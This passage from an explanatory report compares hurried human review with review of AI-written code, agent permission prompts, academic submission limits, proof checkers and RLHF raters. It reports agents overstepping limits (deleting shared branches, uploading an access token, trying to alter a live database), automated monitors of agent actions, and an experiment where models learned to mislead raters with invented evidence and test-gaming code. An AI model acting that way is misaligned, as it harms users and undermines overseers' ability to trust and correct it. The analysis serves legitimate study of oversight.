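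Nobody seems to have repeated these measurements on AI-written code, so they are only a rough guide. Much of what agents write is routine and may be quicker to read. But the reviewer usually can't rely on a colleague having thought about each line, and even the person who submitted the change may not have read it closely.

### What happened when agents wrote more

The amount of AI-written code has grown quickly. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites an estimate that 22 to 29 percent of more than 120,000 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Individual changes may be getting longer too. DX (2026), which sells software for measuring engineers' productivity, puts the average pull request at 72 lines,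 up from 42. At 200 lines an hour, a pull request of that length takes about 22 minutes to read, up from 13.

Many code changes written by AI agents have no record of human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents from a public GitHub dataset. It found no recorded review for 61 percent. Only AI agents had reviewed another 23 percent, and a person had helped review the remaining 16 percent.

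The difference nearly disappeared when the researchers compared agents' pull requests with human-written ones in the same projects, which suggests that neglect of AI-written code in particular explains little of it.

| Measure | Written by an AI agent | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
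| Reviewed with some human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Share of human comments that gave an AI agent instructions | 25.9% | 1.6% |

People took part in about three in ten reviews, whether a person or an agent had written the code. They reviewed agents' changes differently, with about a quarter of their comments telling an agent to do something, such as fix a failed test. These projects evidently review human changes lightly too, but the data don't show how much they reviewed before agents began contributing.

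The records can also understate or overstate human review. This data omits an engineer who reads a change carefully and approves it without a comment, but counts one who glances at it and types "looks good" as a human reviewer. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) used the same collection, restricted to more popular projects, and excluded only 1,249 of 11,048 closed agent pull requests for having no human comment. The two studies must be counting different things, and neither gives a reliable figure for how much code people read.

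In that second sample, projects rejected 39 percent of the agents' pull requests, so some person or process was filtering them. Only some of this filtering was quality control. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which only 36 percent of rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent.

Good data on waiting times are scarce. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research showing that agents' pull requests are usually finished within minutes or hours. This doesn't suggest a long queue, at least in public projects. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. This modest increase per change adds to the increase in the number of changes.

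Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also measured how often merged changes needed a fix within 30 days, meaning a later change to the same files that repaired a fault the first had introduced. An AI model judged which later changes were real fixes, and it agreed with human judges about as often as the humans agreed with each other. In projects with at least 500 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, 3.68 percent of agents' merged changes needed a fix, compared with 2.34 percent of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes, with a plausible range from 1.10 to 2.39.

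The difference is about 13 fixes per 1,000 changes, which many teams would accept in exchange for faster work. It matters more when the volume also rises. At these rates, a team that went from merging 100 human-written changes a month to merging 300 from agents would see follow-up fixes rise from about two a month to 11. In the study, the agent that wrote the change also submitted 70 percent of the fixes, so agents would do most of the repairs.

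Like USDA's violation records, these figures include only faults that someone noticed. They also don't show whether closer review would have prevented the faults, because the researchers did not compare well-reviewed changes with unreviewed ones. The pull requests date from the first half of 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since.

Surveys by DORA, Google's research program on how companies build software, are broader but less exact. Google Cloud says the 2025 survey had nearly 5,000 respondents, of whom 90 percent used AI at work and 30 percent had little or no trust in the code it wrote. Companies that used more AI delivered more software, but their releases were less stable. According to TechTarget, the previous year's survey had linked AI to both slower delivery and less stable releases. DORA thinks strong automated testing and quick feedback protect companies from this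 instability. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) disputes that and reports falling quality at every later stage of the work, but Faros sells engineering analytics, and its findings may not apply beyond the organizations it studied.

*Balancing AI tensions*, by Baolin and Harvey, helps to explain the pattern. It analyzed 1,110 comments that Google engineers wrote in the third quarter of 2025. Many engineers said that the time they saved writing code now went into checking it. Work also shifted from authors to reviewers. An author can generate a huge change in a few minutes and get credit for the speed, while the reviewer still has to check every line.

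### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, after a series of failures on Amazon's shopping site, the *Financial Times* reported that the company would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues (Rogelberg 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg 2026) reports that the site had four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that stopped customers from checking out. An internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss the incidents.

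Amazon says it introduced no such approval requirement. By its account, only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon's cloud division had earlier rejected a *Financial Times* report that its AI coding tools had caused at least two outages (GeekWire, *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report*).

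These incidents are therefore weak evidence that unread AI code causes outages. If Amazon's account is right, the one AI-related failure happened because someone trusted a tool's advice, which sounds more like automation bias than too little time to read.

A sign-off rule is an obvious response to the problem, whether or not Amazon adopted it, but it is limited by how much code senior engineers have time to read. Suppose a senior engineer signs off for six juniors who each produce 500 lines a day with AI. Reading each day's 3,000 lines at 200 an hour would take 15 hours. Unless the company hires more senior engineers or accepts fewer changes, the rule will produce either a long queue or, as at Cigna, signatures on work that nobody has read.

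### AI reviewers

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the code produced by each of the company's engineers rose by 200 percent in a year, and that review became a bottleneck there too. The engineers now have three times as much of each other's code to read, so each line gets a third as much time unless they spend longer reviewing it.

In March 2026 the company released the review tool it had built for itself. When an engineer opens a pull request, several AI agents look for bugs in parallel, recheck what they find to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and usually costs $15 to $25. The tool can't approve a change, so a person still has to do that.

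The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16 percent before it used the tool to 54 percent afterwards. This is a little like rescreening cervical smears, in that a second check of work that would mostly have passed without substantive comment often produced one. The increase suggests that the engineers had been missing problems, although a substantive comment need not be about a bug.

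The tool commented on 84 percent of changes longer than 1,000 lines and 31 percent of those shorter than 50. It caught a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a service's login system. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have noticed the problem. The number of lines is therefore a poor guide to how much attention a change needs.

Engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the tool's findings as incorrect. That is a very low rate of false alarms, provided they checked the findings. But Anthropic doesn't report what share of problems the tool missed, or whether its engineers now read more or less of the code themselves. The rise from 16 to 54 percent could have happened even if they had stopped reading the code and left all the comments to the tool.

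Even so, automated review is cheaper for large changes. A person reading 1,000 lines at 200 an hour needs five hours, which costs far more than $25. For a 40-line change, which takes a person 12 minutes, the advantage is much smaller. A company could use the tool on every change and save its engineers' time for the riskiest ones, as the Swedish mammography program did with its images. To do this safely, the company would need to know how often the tool misses serious bugs in changes it rates as safe.

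The Cisco study contains an early version of a worry about such tools. In about 15 percent of its reviews, the programmer had added notes explaining the change, and reviewers found hardly any defects in these changes. The programmers may have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the reviewers may have just checked that the code matched the notes and stopped thinking about what else might be wrong. The researchers examined 300 of these reviews and favored the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes or raised points the programmer had not mentioned.

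Agents also write fluent explanations of their changes, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research showing that these sometimes misdescribe the code. A human reviewer who has both the agent's explanation and a clean report from an AI reviewer has even more reason to stop thinking. Baolin and Harvey suggest giving the author AI feedback before the human review starts, so that the author can fix the problems. This resembles company sorting in a meat plant, where it is also unclear how carefully anyone will look at what remains.

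### Clicking yes

An agent's actions need a different kind of check from its code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can delete files, install software and send data over the internet. By default, it originally asked the user for permission before each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents at the company in which an agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database.

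Users approved 93 percent of these requests, according to that article, and 97 percent, according to Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company attributes these high rates partly to approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests may be fine. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, two of them dangerous. A careful user refuses those two and 28 harmless ones that they would rather handle differently, approving 97 percent. A careless user who refuses 30 at random has the same approval rate but will probably let both dangerous requests through. As with insurance denials, how often people overrule the machine doesn't show whether they are careful.

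In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study, and in each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers who saw the command early in a session caught it about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

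The second comparison is consistent with fatigue, but it compares different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Those who got through more than 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own. A developer whose own database is at stake may be more careful. Still, the 13.6 percent rate would have to improve enormously to be a dependable safeguard.

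People pay attention to some requests. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Rejecting a plan may just mean asking for a revision, so this rate doesn't measure how many errors users catch. But a plan is a single decision, in ordinary language, about something the user cares about, while an approval request may be for an obscure command that follows dozens of others.

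Many users have stopped answering permission requests. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Users seem to approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. The Decoder, describing an Anthropic study from February 2026, reports that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent among users with about 750 sessions behind them. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, with the rate rising from about 5 to 9 percent. They appear to have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. Part of the change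 may reflect how the product was set up. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's text, notes that users had to turn off step-by-step approval themselves and may have needed time to adjust the settings to their liking.

Watching an agent and interrupting it when necessary is probably a better use of attention than reading hundreds of routine approval requests. This works well when the agent goes wrong over several minutes, but badly when a single command deletes a database, because the damage is done before anyone can interrupt.

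### Replacing the click with a machine

Since August 2026, Anthropic has let an automated check called auto mode make most of these decisions by default for many users. The agent may read files and edit those inside the project without any check. Other actions go first to a fast filter that blocks when in doubt, and anything it flags goes to a slower check that reasons about whether the user authorized the action. Neither stage receives the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't influence the decision. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

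In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it would have allowed. These figures imply that auto mode missed 116 commands and the testers caught 5 percent of those. Using both checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, which suggests that a second check adds little if the person doing it has stopped reading.

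Auto mode did somewhat worse on real mistakes. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed 17 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. It blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions, so it should rarely annoy users.

Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in its use. Its business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25 percent more pull requests. The main limitation, which the company acknowledges, is that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. The company still advises people to check the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems.

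Someone also has to review the extra pull requests. A developer who no longer has to approve each command can run an agent for hours and then give a colleague a quarter more code to read.

### Who sets the pace

Software teams can leave code until tomorrow, and they have several other protections that a meat plant lacks. Automated tests can check every change for known problems without taking anyone's attention, although they check only what someone thought to test, and the agent that wrote the code may also have written the tests. A team can usually reverse a bad change, and in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, half of the follow-up fixes made within 30 days came in the first week. But reversing a change doesn't undo harm it has already done, such as leaking a password or preventing customers from checking out for six hours.

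Every change also stays on record, usually with the approver's name, so a company could recheck a sample of changes, as smear laboratories do with slides. This would be much easier than planting diseased chickens on a line to test inspectors.

The reviewer and the author often work for the same firm. The firm has a reason to want real review, because it may lose customers if it ships broken software. It can also decide to write less code if its engineers can't keep up, a choice that public projects flooded with submissions from strangers don't have. But the firm has no outside official with legal authority to slow production, like the inspector in charge at a meat plant. A reviewer who delays a release also delays colleagues, and perhaps the manager who sets the reviewer's pay.

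The comparison with meat inspection is therefore strongest where deadlines or output targets decide how long a review can take. If a manager counts merged changes, an engineer who spends a day reading 1,600 lines gets little credit for it, so it makes sense to skim. Baolin and Harvey advise companies to stop measuring productivity by the amount of code, because AI makes that easy to inflate. The cybersecurity consultant Lukasz Olejnik, whom Rogelberg interviewed about Amazon, similarly objected to "speed for its own sake".

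Approval requests are harder to fit into the comparison because the agent waits as long as the user likes, which gives the user more control of the pace than any meat inspector has. Most of Anthropic's testers still approved the dangerous command. They may have been hurrying to finish the study, but no one else was setting their pace. People who control the pace have the chance to look carefully, but they also need a reason to expect that looking will be worthwhile.

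For code review, a team could borrow a rule from the old hog-staffing tables, which allowed a faster line only if there were more inspectors. Five engineers who each review 200 lines an hour for two hours a day can read 2,000 lines a day. If their agents write 6,000 lines a day, the team can add reviewers, hold back the other 4,000, or merge them with only tests and automated review. The last option may be reasonable for low-risk code, as long as the team records which lines no person has read.

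## Conferences and open-source projects that limited what they would review

Most of the reviewers described so far have to check whatever arrives. A federal inspector can slow a pork line only on certain grounds, and an engineer who holds up a colleague's code may also delay the manager's release. The people who run a conference, a journal or a volunteer software project have more freedom to decide what they review and on what terms. Several have recently limited AI-assisted submissions, though the volume has mostly kept rising.

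### STOC 2027

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its 2025 and 2026 editions each received about 800 papers. On November 3, 2026, the day after the deadline for the 2027 edition, STOC's public list showed 1,665 papers.

A program committee of 99 researchers, with help from outside reviewers, has until February 1 to choose among the submitted papers. If three members read each paper, the average member has about 50 to read. With 800 papers, the average would have been 24.

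In *Explaining the New Policies*, STOC's committee predicted 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. Two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, had just grown by 50 and 66 percent in a year, and ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had gone from 20,000 papers to 60,000.

Besides volume, the committee worried that AI now lets people solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone cares about them. Researchers in the field usually don't submit their weaker papers to STOC, but authors who don't know its standards may. If the committee accepts their work, these authors may be unable to answer basic questions about it at the conference, which is partly meant to help researchers learn from each other.

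The committee responded with several rules, which it calls experiments:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- The organizers publish every submission under its authors' names, and all the authors must be human.
- An author must record a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the paper.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but should disclose how.

Publication is meant to discourage unfinished drafts. It also lets reviewers put a paper into an AI model without breaking confidentiality.

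The video is the most unusual requirement. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides, but a human author must give the talk on screen. The 1,665 videos would run for at least 555 hours in total. Reviewers don't have to watch them, but may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. This is hard to reconcile with the committee's assurance that it is still mainly evaluating the paper.

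A paper without a video by November 16 counts as withdrawn, so the committee may now have fewer than 1,665 to review. No later count seems to be public. The November 3 total was above the committee's main forecast, even though authors knew about the rules. Without the rules, there might have been more papers, but STOC has no comparison that would show this.

### Who pays for a bad submission

A person gains from submitting something, on average, when

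p × R > c

where p is the chance of success, R is the reward and c is what it costs to prepare and send. Suppose a bug report has a 1 percent chance of earning $1,000. It is worth $10 on average, which is too little for a day's work but plenty for a minute with an AI model. The reviewer's time doesn't appear in the formula, because the submitter doesn't pay for it.

Mathematicians made the same complaint in the *Open Letter about the Mathathon*. They objected to a Caltech event where participants would prompt AI models to solve open research problems, using $2 million in credits from Anthropic and OpenAI. They argued that mathematicians would have to verify the results without pay or recognition.

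The curl project maintains a free program for transferring data over the internet, which a huge number of devices use. In 2019 it began paying people who reported security holes. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in the blog post *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that the project was getting about two reports a week. Three or four members of the seven-person security team worked on each report, each spending half an hour to three hours on it. Stenberg judged about a fifth of the year's reports to be AI-written junk, and only about one in 20 described a real vulnerability.

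Stenberg stopped the payments at the end of January 2026. By then, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), the project had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The share of valid reports fell from above 15 percent in earlier years to below 5 percent in 2025. If three people each spend half an hour on a report, finding one real vulnerability takes 10 hours of their combined time when 15 percent of reports are valid, and 30 hours when 5 percent are.

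curl still accepts reports, but it set R to zero, at least in cash. It also raised c by warning that it would ban and publicly ridicule people who wasted its time. By that spring, Stenberg was saying that the junk had almost disappeared. But reports were arriving faster than before, and many were good ones that people had found with AI, so the team was still struggling to keep up.

Ending the payments may have deterred people from sending junk reports. AI models were also getting better at finding real bugs, which would have happened anyway and could explain much of the improvement. Either way, removing the reward addresses bad reports and does little for a team that has more good reports than it can handle.

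Universities can reduce the reward for volume too. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes a proposal by a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider any number of a candidate's works from before July 2026 but at most three from then on, chosen by the candidate. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, reports that many European employers and funders already judge people on about three papers, though the practice is far from universal. The limit doesn't stop anyone from publishing, and it will relieve conferences only if enough employers adopt it.

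### Quotas

Quotas limit how much each person can submit, regardless of quality. Besides STOC, both arXiv and a political science journal introduced them in autumn 2026. ArXiv is the largest server for preprints, which are papers that authors share before peer review.

| | Limit per person | Whose limit a paper counts against | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOC | Five per conference | Every author's | On request, with reasons |
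| *American Journal of Political Science* | Three in any 12 months | Every author's | A fourth paper, on request, once a year |
| arXiv | Two a month, and three active at once | Only the submitter's | |

The differences in the third column matter a great deal to large teams. A lab of ten people could post 20 papers a month on arXiv by taking turns to submit, and the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit this way. If the lab's director is an author of every paper, the same lab could send the political science journal only three or four a year. A limit that counts every author is harder to evade, but one prolific author can use up their coauthors' chances to submit. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), Fortnow worries about students whose adviser has already reached five papers.

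The American Journal of Political Science's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) says that submissions rose 19 percent in a year and that one scholar sent six manuscripts in four months. The editors think their limit of three submissions is very unlikely to keep out good work, because they know of nobody who has recently published more than three articles there in 12 months. But authors can't tell which of their papers the journal will accept. Someone who submits six papers, each with a one-in-ten chance, can expect 0.6 acceptances, and the limit cuts that to 0.3. The editors hope authors will choose their best three, which would reduce the loss if authors judge their own work well.

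arXiv's volunteer moderators used to restrain the rare person who submitted far more than anyone could plausibly write. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that AI has removed that natural limit. arXiv received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter generated almost 9,000 support tickets. It introduced the quota on October 1 as a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

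Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that the server received 42,152 papers in October, another record and about 4 percent more than in September. One month is too short to judge the policy, but the rise isn't surprising, because a cap on each submitter doesn't limit how many people submit, and most people probably never sent three papers in a month.

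The open-science advocate Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv is punishing everyone for the behavior of a few. According to arXiv, a relatively small share of authors send large numbers of poor papers. Those authors can rotate submitters, while a student posting thesis chapters has to wait. Rejected papers count against the limit, so one moderator's mistake can use up half a researcher's monthly allowance. In Avasthi's view, arXiv has made the pace of publishing science depend on how many hours its volunteers can spare.

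A quota harms some authors by making them wait, and they will notice and complain. But without a quota, if the number of papers doubles and moderators' hours stay fixed, each paper gets half the attention, and moderators make hurried decisions that nobody outside can see.

### Proof of understanding, and refusal

A better test would be to ask for the data, code and version histories behind a paper, as Avasthi suggests. A researcher who did the work already has them, and faking them convincingly for hundreds of papers would be hard. Moderators could let submissions with these records through quickly and spend their time on the rest.

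STOC's video works on the same principle. Someone who understands a proof can explain it in an afternoon, but someone who got it from an AI model has to learn it first. Under the hiring proposal, candidates would explain their work in a similar way, such as in a "chalk talk" at a blackboard. A live talk is a stricter test than a video because the audience can interrupt. An author could read an AI-written script in a video, though Fortnow thinks viewers would probably notice.

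Fortnow is more concerned that judging papers by their videos will hurt non-native English speakers and feed reviewers' unconscious biases. STOC has also given up anonymous review, which it had adopted in 2023. Fortnow approves of that change, but a newcomer with a good paper now competes with famous researchers without anonymity. FOCS, STOC's sister conference, is asking its community about videos, quotas and anonymity for 2027. The *FOCS community survey* by Rabani, Canetti and Servedio is open until January 4.

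Refusing a whole category of work is the simplest limit to enforce. In autumn 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers unless they had already passed peer review, a change that Avasthi attributes mostly to anxiety about AI-generated content. A moderator can confirm that a paper was accepted much faster than they can read a long survey. But the rule shifts the reading to journals and conferences, which also have too many papers, and it delays good surveys along with bad ones.

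### Proof checkers

Software can check mathematical proofs without getting tired. An author can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if one doesn't follow, however persuasive the accompanying text is.

A proof checker's kernel applies the same rules to every proof, however many it checks. Suppose a tenth of all proofs are wrong, and a human reviewer misses 20 percent of the wrong ones when reading ten papers but 30 percent when reading 20 in the same time. Doubling the number of papers then triples the expected number of wrong proofs that get through, from 0.2 to 0.6. A proof checker only needs more computing time to handle more papers. The kernel could contain a bug, but it is small enough for experts to study closely, and a second, independently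 written checker can recheck the proofs.

This differs from asking an AI model to read a proof written in ordinary English. Fortnow says recent models have become much better at that, which could free committee members to think about a paper's quality. But the models can still miss a gap or accept a bad argument.

A proof checker establishes only that the formal statement follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file, so a person still has to confirm that the statement means what the paper claims. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that a − b is never negative, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. It will also accept a proof that every even prime greater than two is a perfect square, because no such prime exists to be an exception. Mistakes like these can go unnoticed among dozens of definitions, and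 an author could also slip in an assumption that makes a hard theorem easy. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, but a person has to decide whether they are acceptable.

Reading the statement and definitions usually takes far less time than checking a long proof, but people still have to do it, and the work grows with the number of papers. At half an hour each, 1,665 papers would take 833 hours, or more than eight hours for every member of STOC's committee. The members would still have to decide which results are new and interesting, and whether the authors can explain them.

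## Raters who train AI models: hurried judgments and models that learn to pass them

When a rater approves a wrong answer from an AI model in training, the model becomes more likely to give similar answers, whereas passing a diseased chicken doesn't make the next chicken more likely to be diseased. If raters are in a hurry, training may favor the errors that hurried people miss. The main experiment on this question found a large effect, but its setup had serious faults. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of giving raters more time.

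### How ratings train a model

Companies often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one, or grade single answers.
2. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those choices.
3. They adjust the chatbot until its answers score well with the reward model.

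In the usual version of the second step, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and developers fit the scores so that they predict how often people prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If the scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50 percent. If A is one point ahead, it is 73 percent.

Developers need the reward model because people can't rate every answer that a chatbot produces in training. It applies the raters' habits to a huge number of answers that nobody reads. Random errors mostly cancel out over many ratings, but systematic ones don't. If hurried raters tend to prefer a confident answer to a correct one, the reward model will score confident answers highly.

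### How long raters get

Most of what is known about raters' working pace comes from the raters themselves. OSnews quotes a 2023 Bloomberg report about Google's contract workers, who assessed answers on subjects such as medication doses and state laws without special expertise. Their deadlines could be as short as three minutes. Some earned as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, or 70 cents for a three-minute check. Three minutes is more than 500 times as long as a poultry inspector has per bird on the fastest lines, but a rater who doesn't know the right dose has to find and read a reliable source in that time.

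In 2025 the *Guardian* reported similar complaints at GlobalLogic, a contractor that has supplied Google with thousands of US raters at $16 to $21 an hour. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* describes one rater who felt pressure to work faster while handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Others described tight deadlines and guidelines that kept changing. The Nation (2025) cites an estimate by someone who works with the raters that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers through seven to ten contractors. No company seems to have published an average time per task.

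Google replied that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, these ratings do not train a reward model. They could still affect the product indirectly, because a company that releases the best-rated of several versions of a model is selecting for whatever raters like.

### An experiment with misled raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people judged a model's answers before and after this kind of training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, hired through a freelancing site, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to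 decide whether it was correct. The students could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One imitated people's ratings of similar answers and arguments. The other was trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models, often after only a minute or so. For programs, the reward was whether the code passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. The researchers meant this to imitate the students, who in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

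| Task and source of reward | Miss rate before training | Miss rate after | Share of all judgments that were wrong, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The miss rate is the share of wrong answers that raters approved. Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but raters approved their output 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than chance.

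The raters used the full three minutes for passages before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier. The output had changed. Before training, the model's case for a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs had typically failed the first test a student wrote, but after training some passed all of the student's tests. One such program passed only 27 percent of the benchmark's own tests. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so students had to rely more on their tests.

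The time limit probably made the raters easier to mislead. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), which would take roughly 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. But every rater had the same limit, so the experiment doesn't measure how many more errors they would have caught with more time. Hurried ratings also didn't create the misleading model in the first row, since the people whose ratings trained its reward model had no time limit. The program task is closer to a test of hurried approval, because its reward imitated a reviewer who stops after two easy checks.

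For comparison, the researchers also trained models directly on whether the answer was correct. These models improved at the tasks, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not the training method itself.

### Missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models scored each answer and its argument without the passage needed to check them. The model in training got only the start of the passage, which for about 87 percent of the questions didn't contain enough information to find the answer. A model in that position can't learn to answer correctly and can raise its score only by sounding more convincing.

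The critics then reran the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, using a newer model and giving both programs the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. The reward hacking, here meaning that the model's score rises while its accuracy falls, disappeared. But it also disappeared when they kept the newer model and cut the passages again, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation.

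Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and used no human raters, so it is unknown whether people would have found the improved model's remaining errors harder to spot. For the programming task, they found that about a third of the prompts had also been cut short, and that a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

The original researchers told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, since human evaluators don't see everything either. They have a point, because a rater with three minutes for a 15-minute passage also has to judge largely by the argument. But the researchers did not mention these limits in their paper, and a developer training a commercial model would normally give the model the text it was being asked about. The experiment is best read as an extreme case in which neither the model nor the reward had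 much connection to the truth, and its percentages shouldn't be taken as estimates for commercial chatbots.

The critics don't dispute the general risk. They say training on user feedback has already produced misleading behavior in real products. But they doubt that one can learn much from this experiment about how often it happens with paid raters.

### Selection for errors that reviewers miss

Careless approval can improve a model and still make its errors harder to catch. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right, 20 have obvious errors and 20 have subtle ones. Raters approve every right answer, and developers train the model to produce the three kinds of answer in the same proportions as the approved set.

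| | Hurried rater | Careful rater |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors approved | 10% | 10% |
| Subtle errors approved | 80% | 20% |
| Right answers, before and after training | 60%, then 77% | 60%, then 91% |
| Rater's miss rate, before and after training | 45%, then 72% | 15%, then 17% |

The hurried rater still makes the model better. But eight out of nine of the remaining errors are now subtle, so another hurried check catches far fewer of them. In general, if m is the average miss rate across the model's errors and v is the variance of the miss rate between them, the miss rate after one round of this training is:

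m_new = m + v ÷ m

It rises whenever a rater misses some kinds of error more often than others, as nearly everyone does. Extra time helps most when spent on the errors people usually overlook.

The outcome is worse for questions the model can't answer. With no right answers available, the hurried rater can only choose between errors, and the share of subtle errors rises from 50 to 89 percent after one round. This fits the dispute over the missing passages, since the model learned to give right answers once it could. It also suggests that hurried ratings do the most harm on the hardest questions, which raters are least able to check.

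Company sorting of carcasses has a milder version of the same effect. If sorters remove the obvious defects, most of those that reach the federal inspector are hard to see, and the inspector's miss rate rises even if nobody is trying to hide anything. But carcasses don't change in response to the inspector, and sorting doesn't create subtle defects, whereas a model in training can come to produce more of them.

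Meat plants also adapt to what the government measures. In USDA's poultry pilot, many plants added antimicrobial rinses, and early results from seven plants showed slightly less *Salmonella* but more visible defects. The plants may have been concentrating on the bacteria that FSIS cared most about, although the figures don't prove it. So meat and AI differ partly in degree, but the difference is large. A plant adapts when a manager notices what inspectors look for and decides to spend money on it, whereas training can exploit any consistent habit in the ratings, including ones that neither the raters nor the developers know about.

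### AI help for the reviewer

One proposed remedy is to give raters an AI assistant that finds problems. It might write a critique of the answer, generate tests for a program, or argue against another model in a debate. Wen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported that model-written critiques help catch bugs in model-written code. Software companies now sell automated review on a similar principle. Wen and colleagues object that most research on such assistants hasn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones hurried raters need help with.

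A critique is most useful when it shortens the rater's task. A rater who can't read a whole passage in three minutes can easily check whether a particular quotation appears in it. If the critique only gives an opinion, the rater has two things to judge in the same three minutes and may defer to the critic, as hurried pathologists sometimes did with an AI's estimate.

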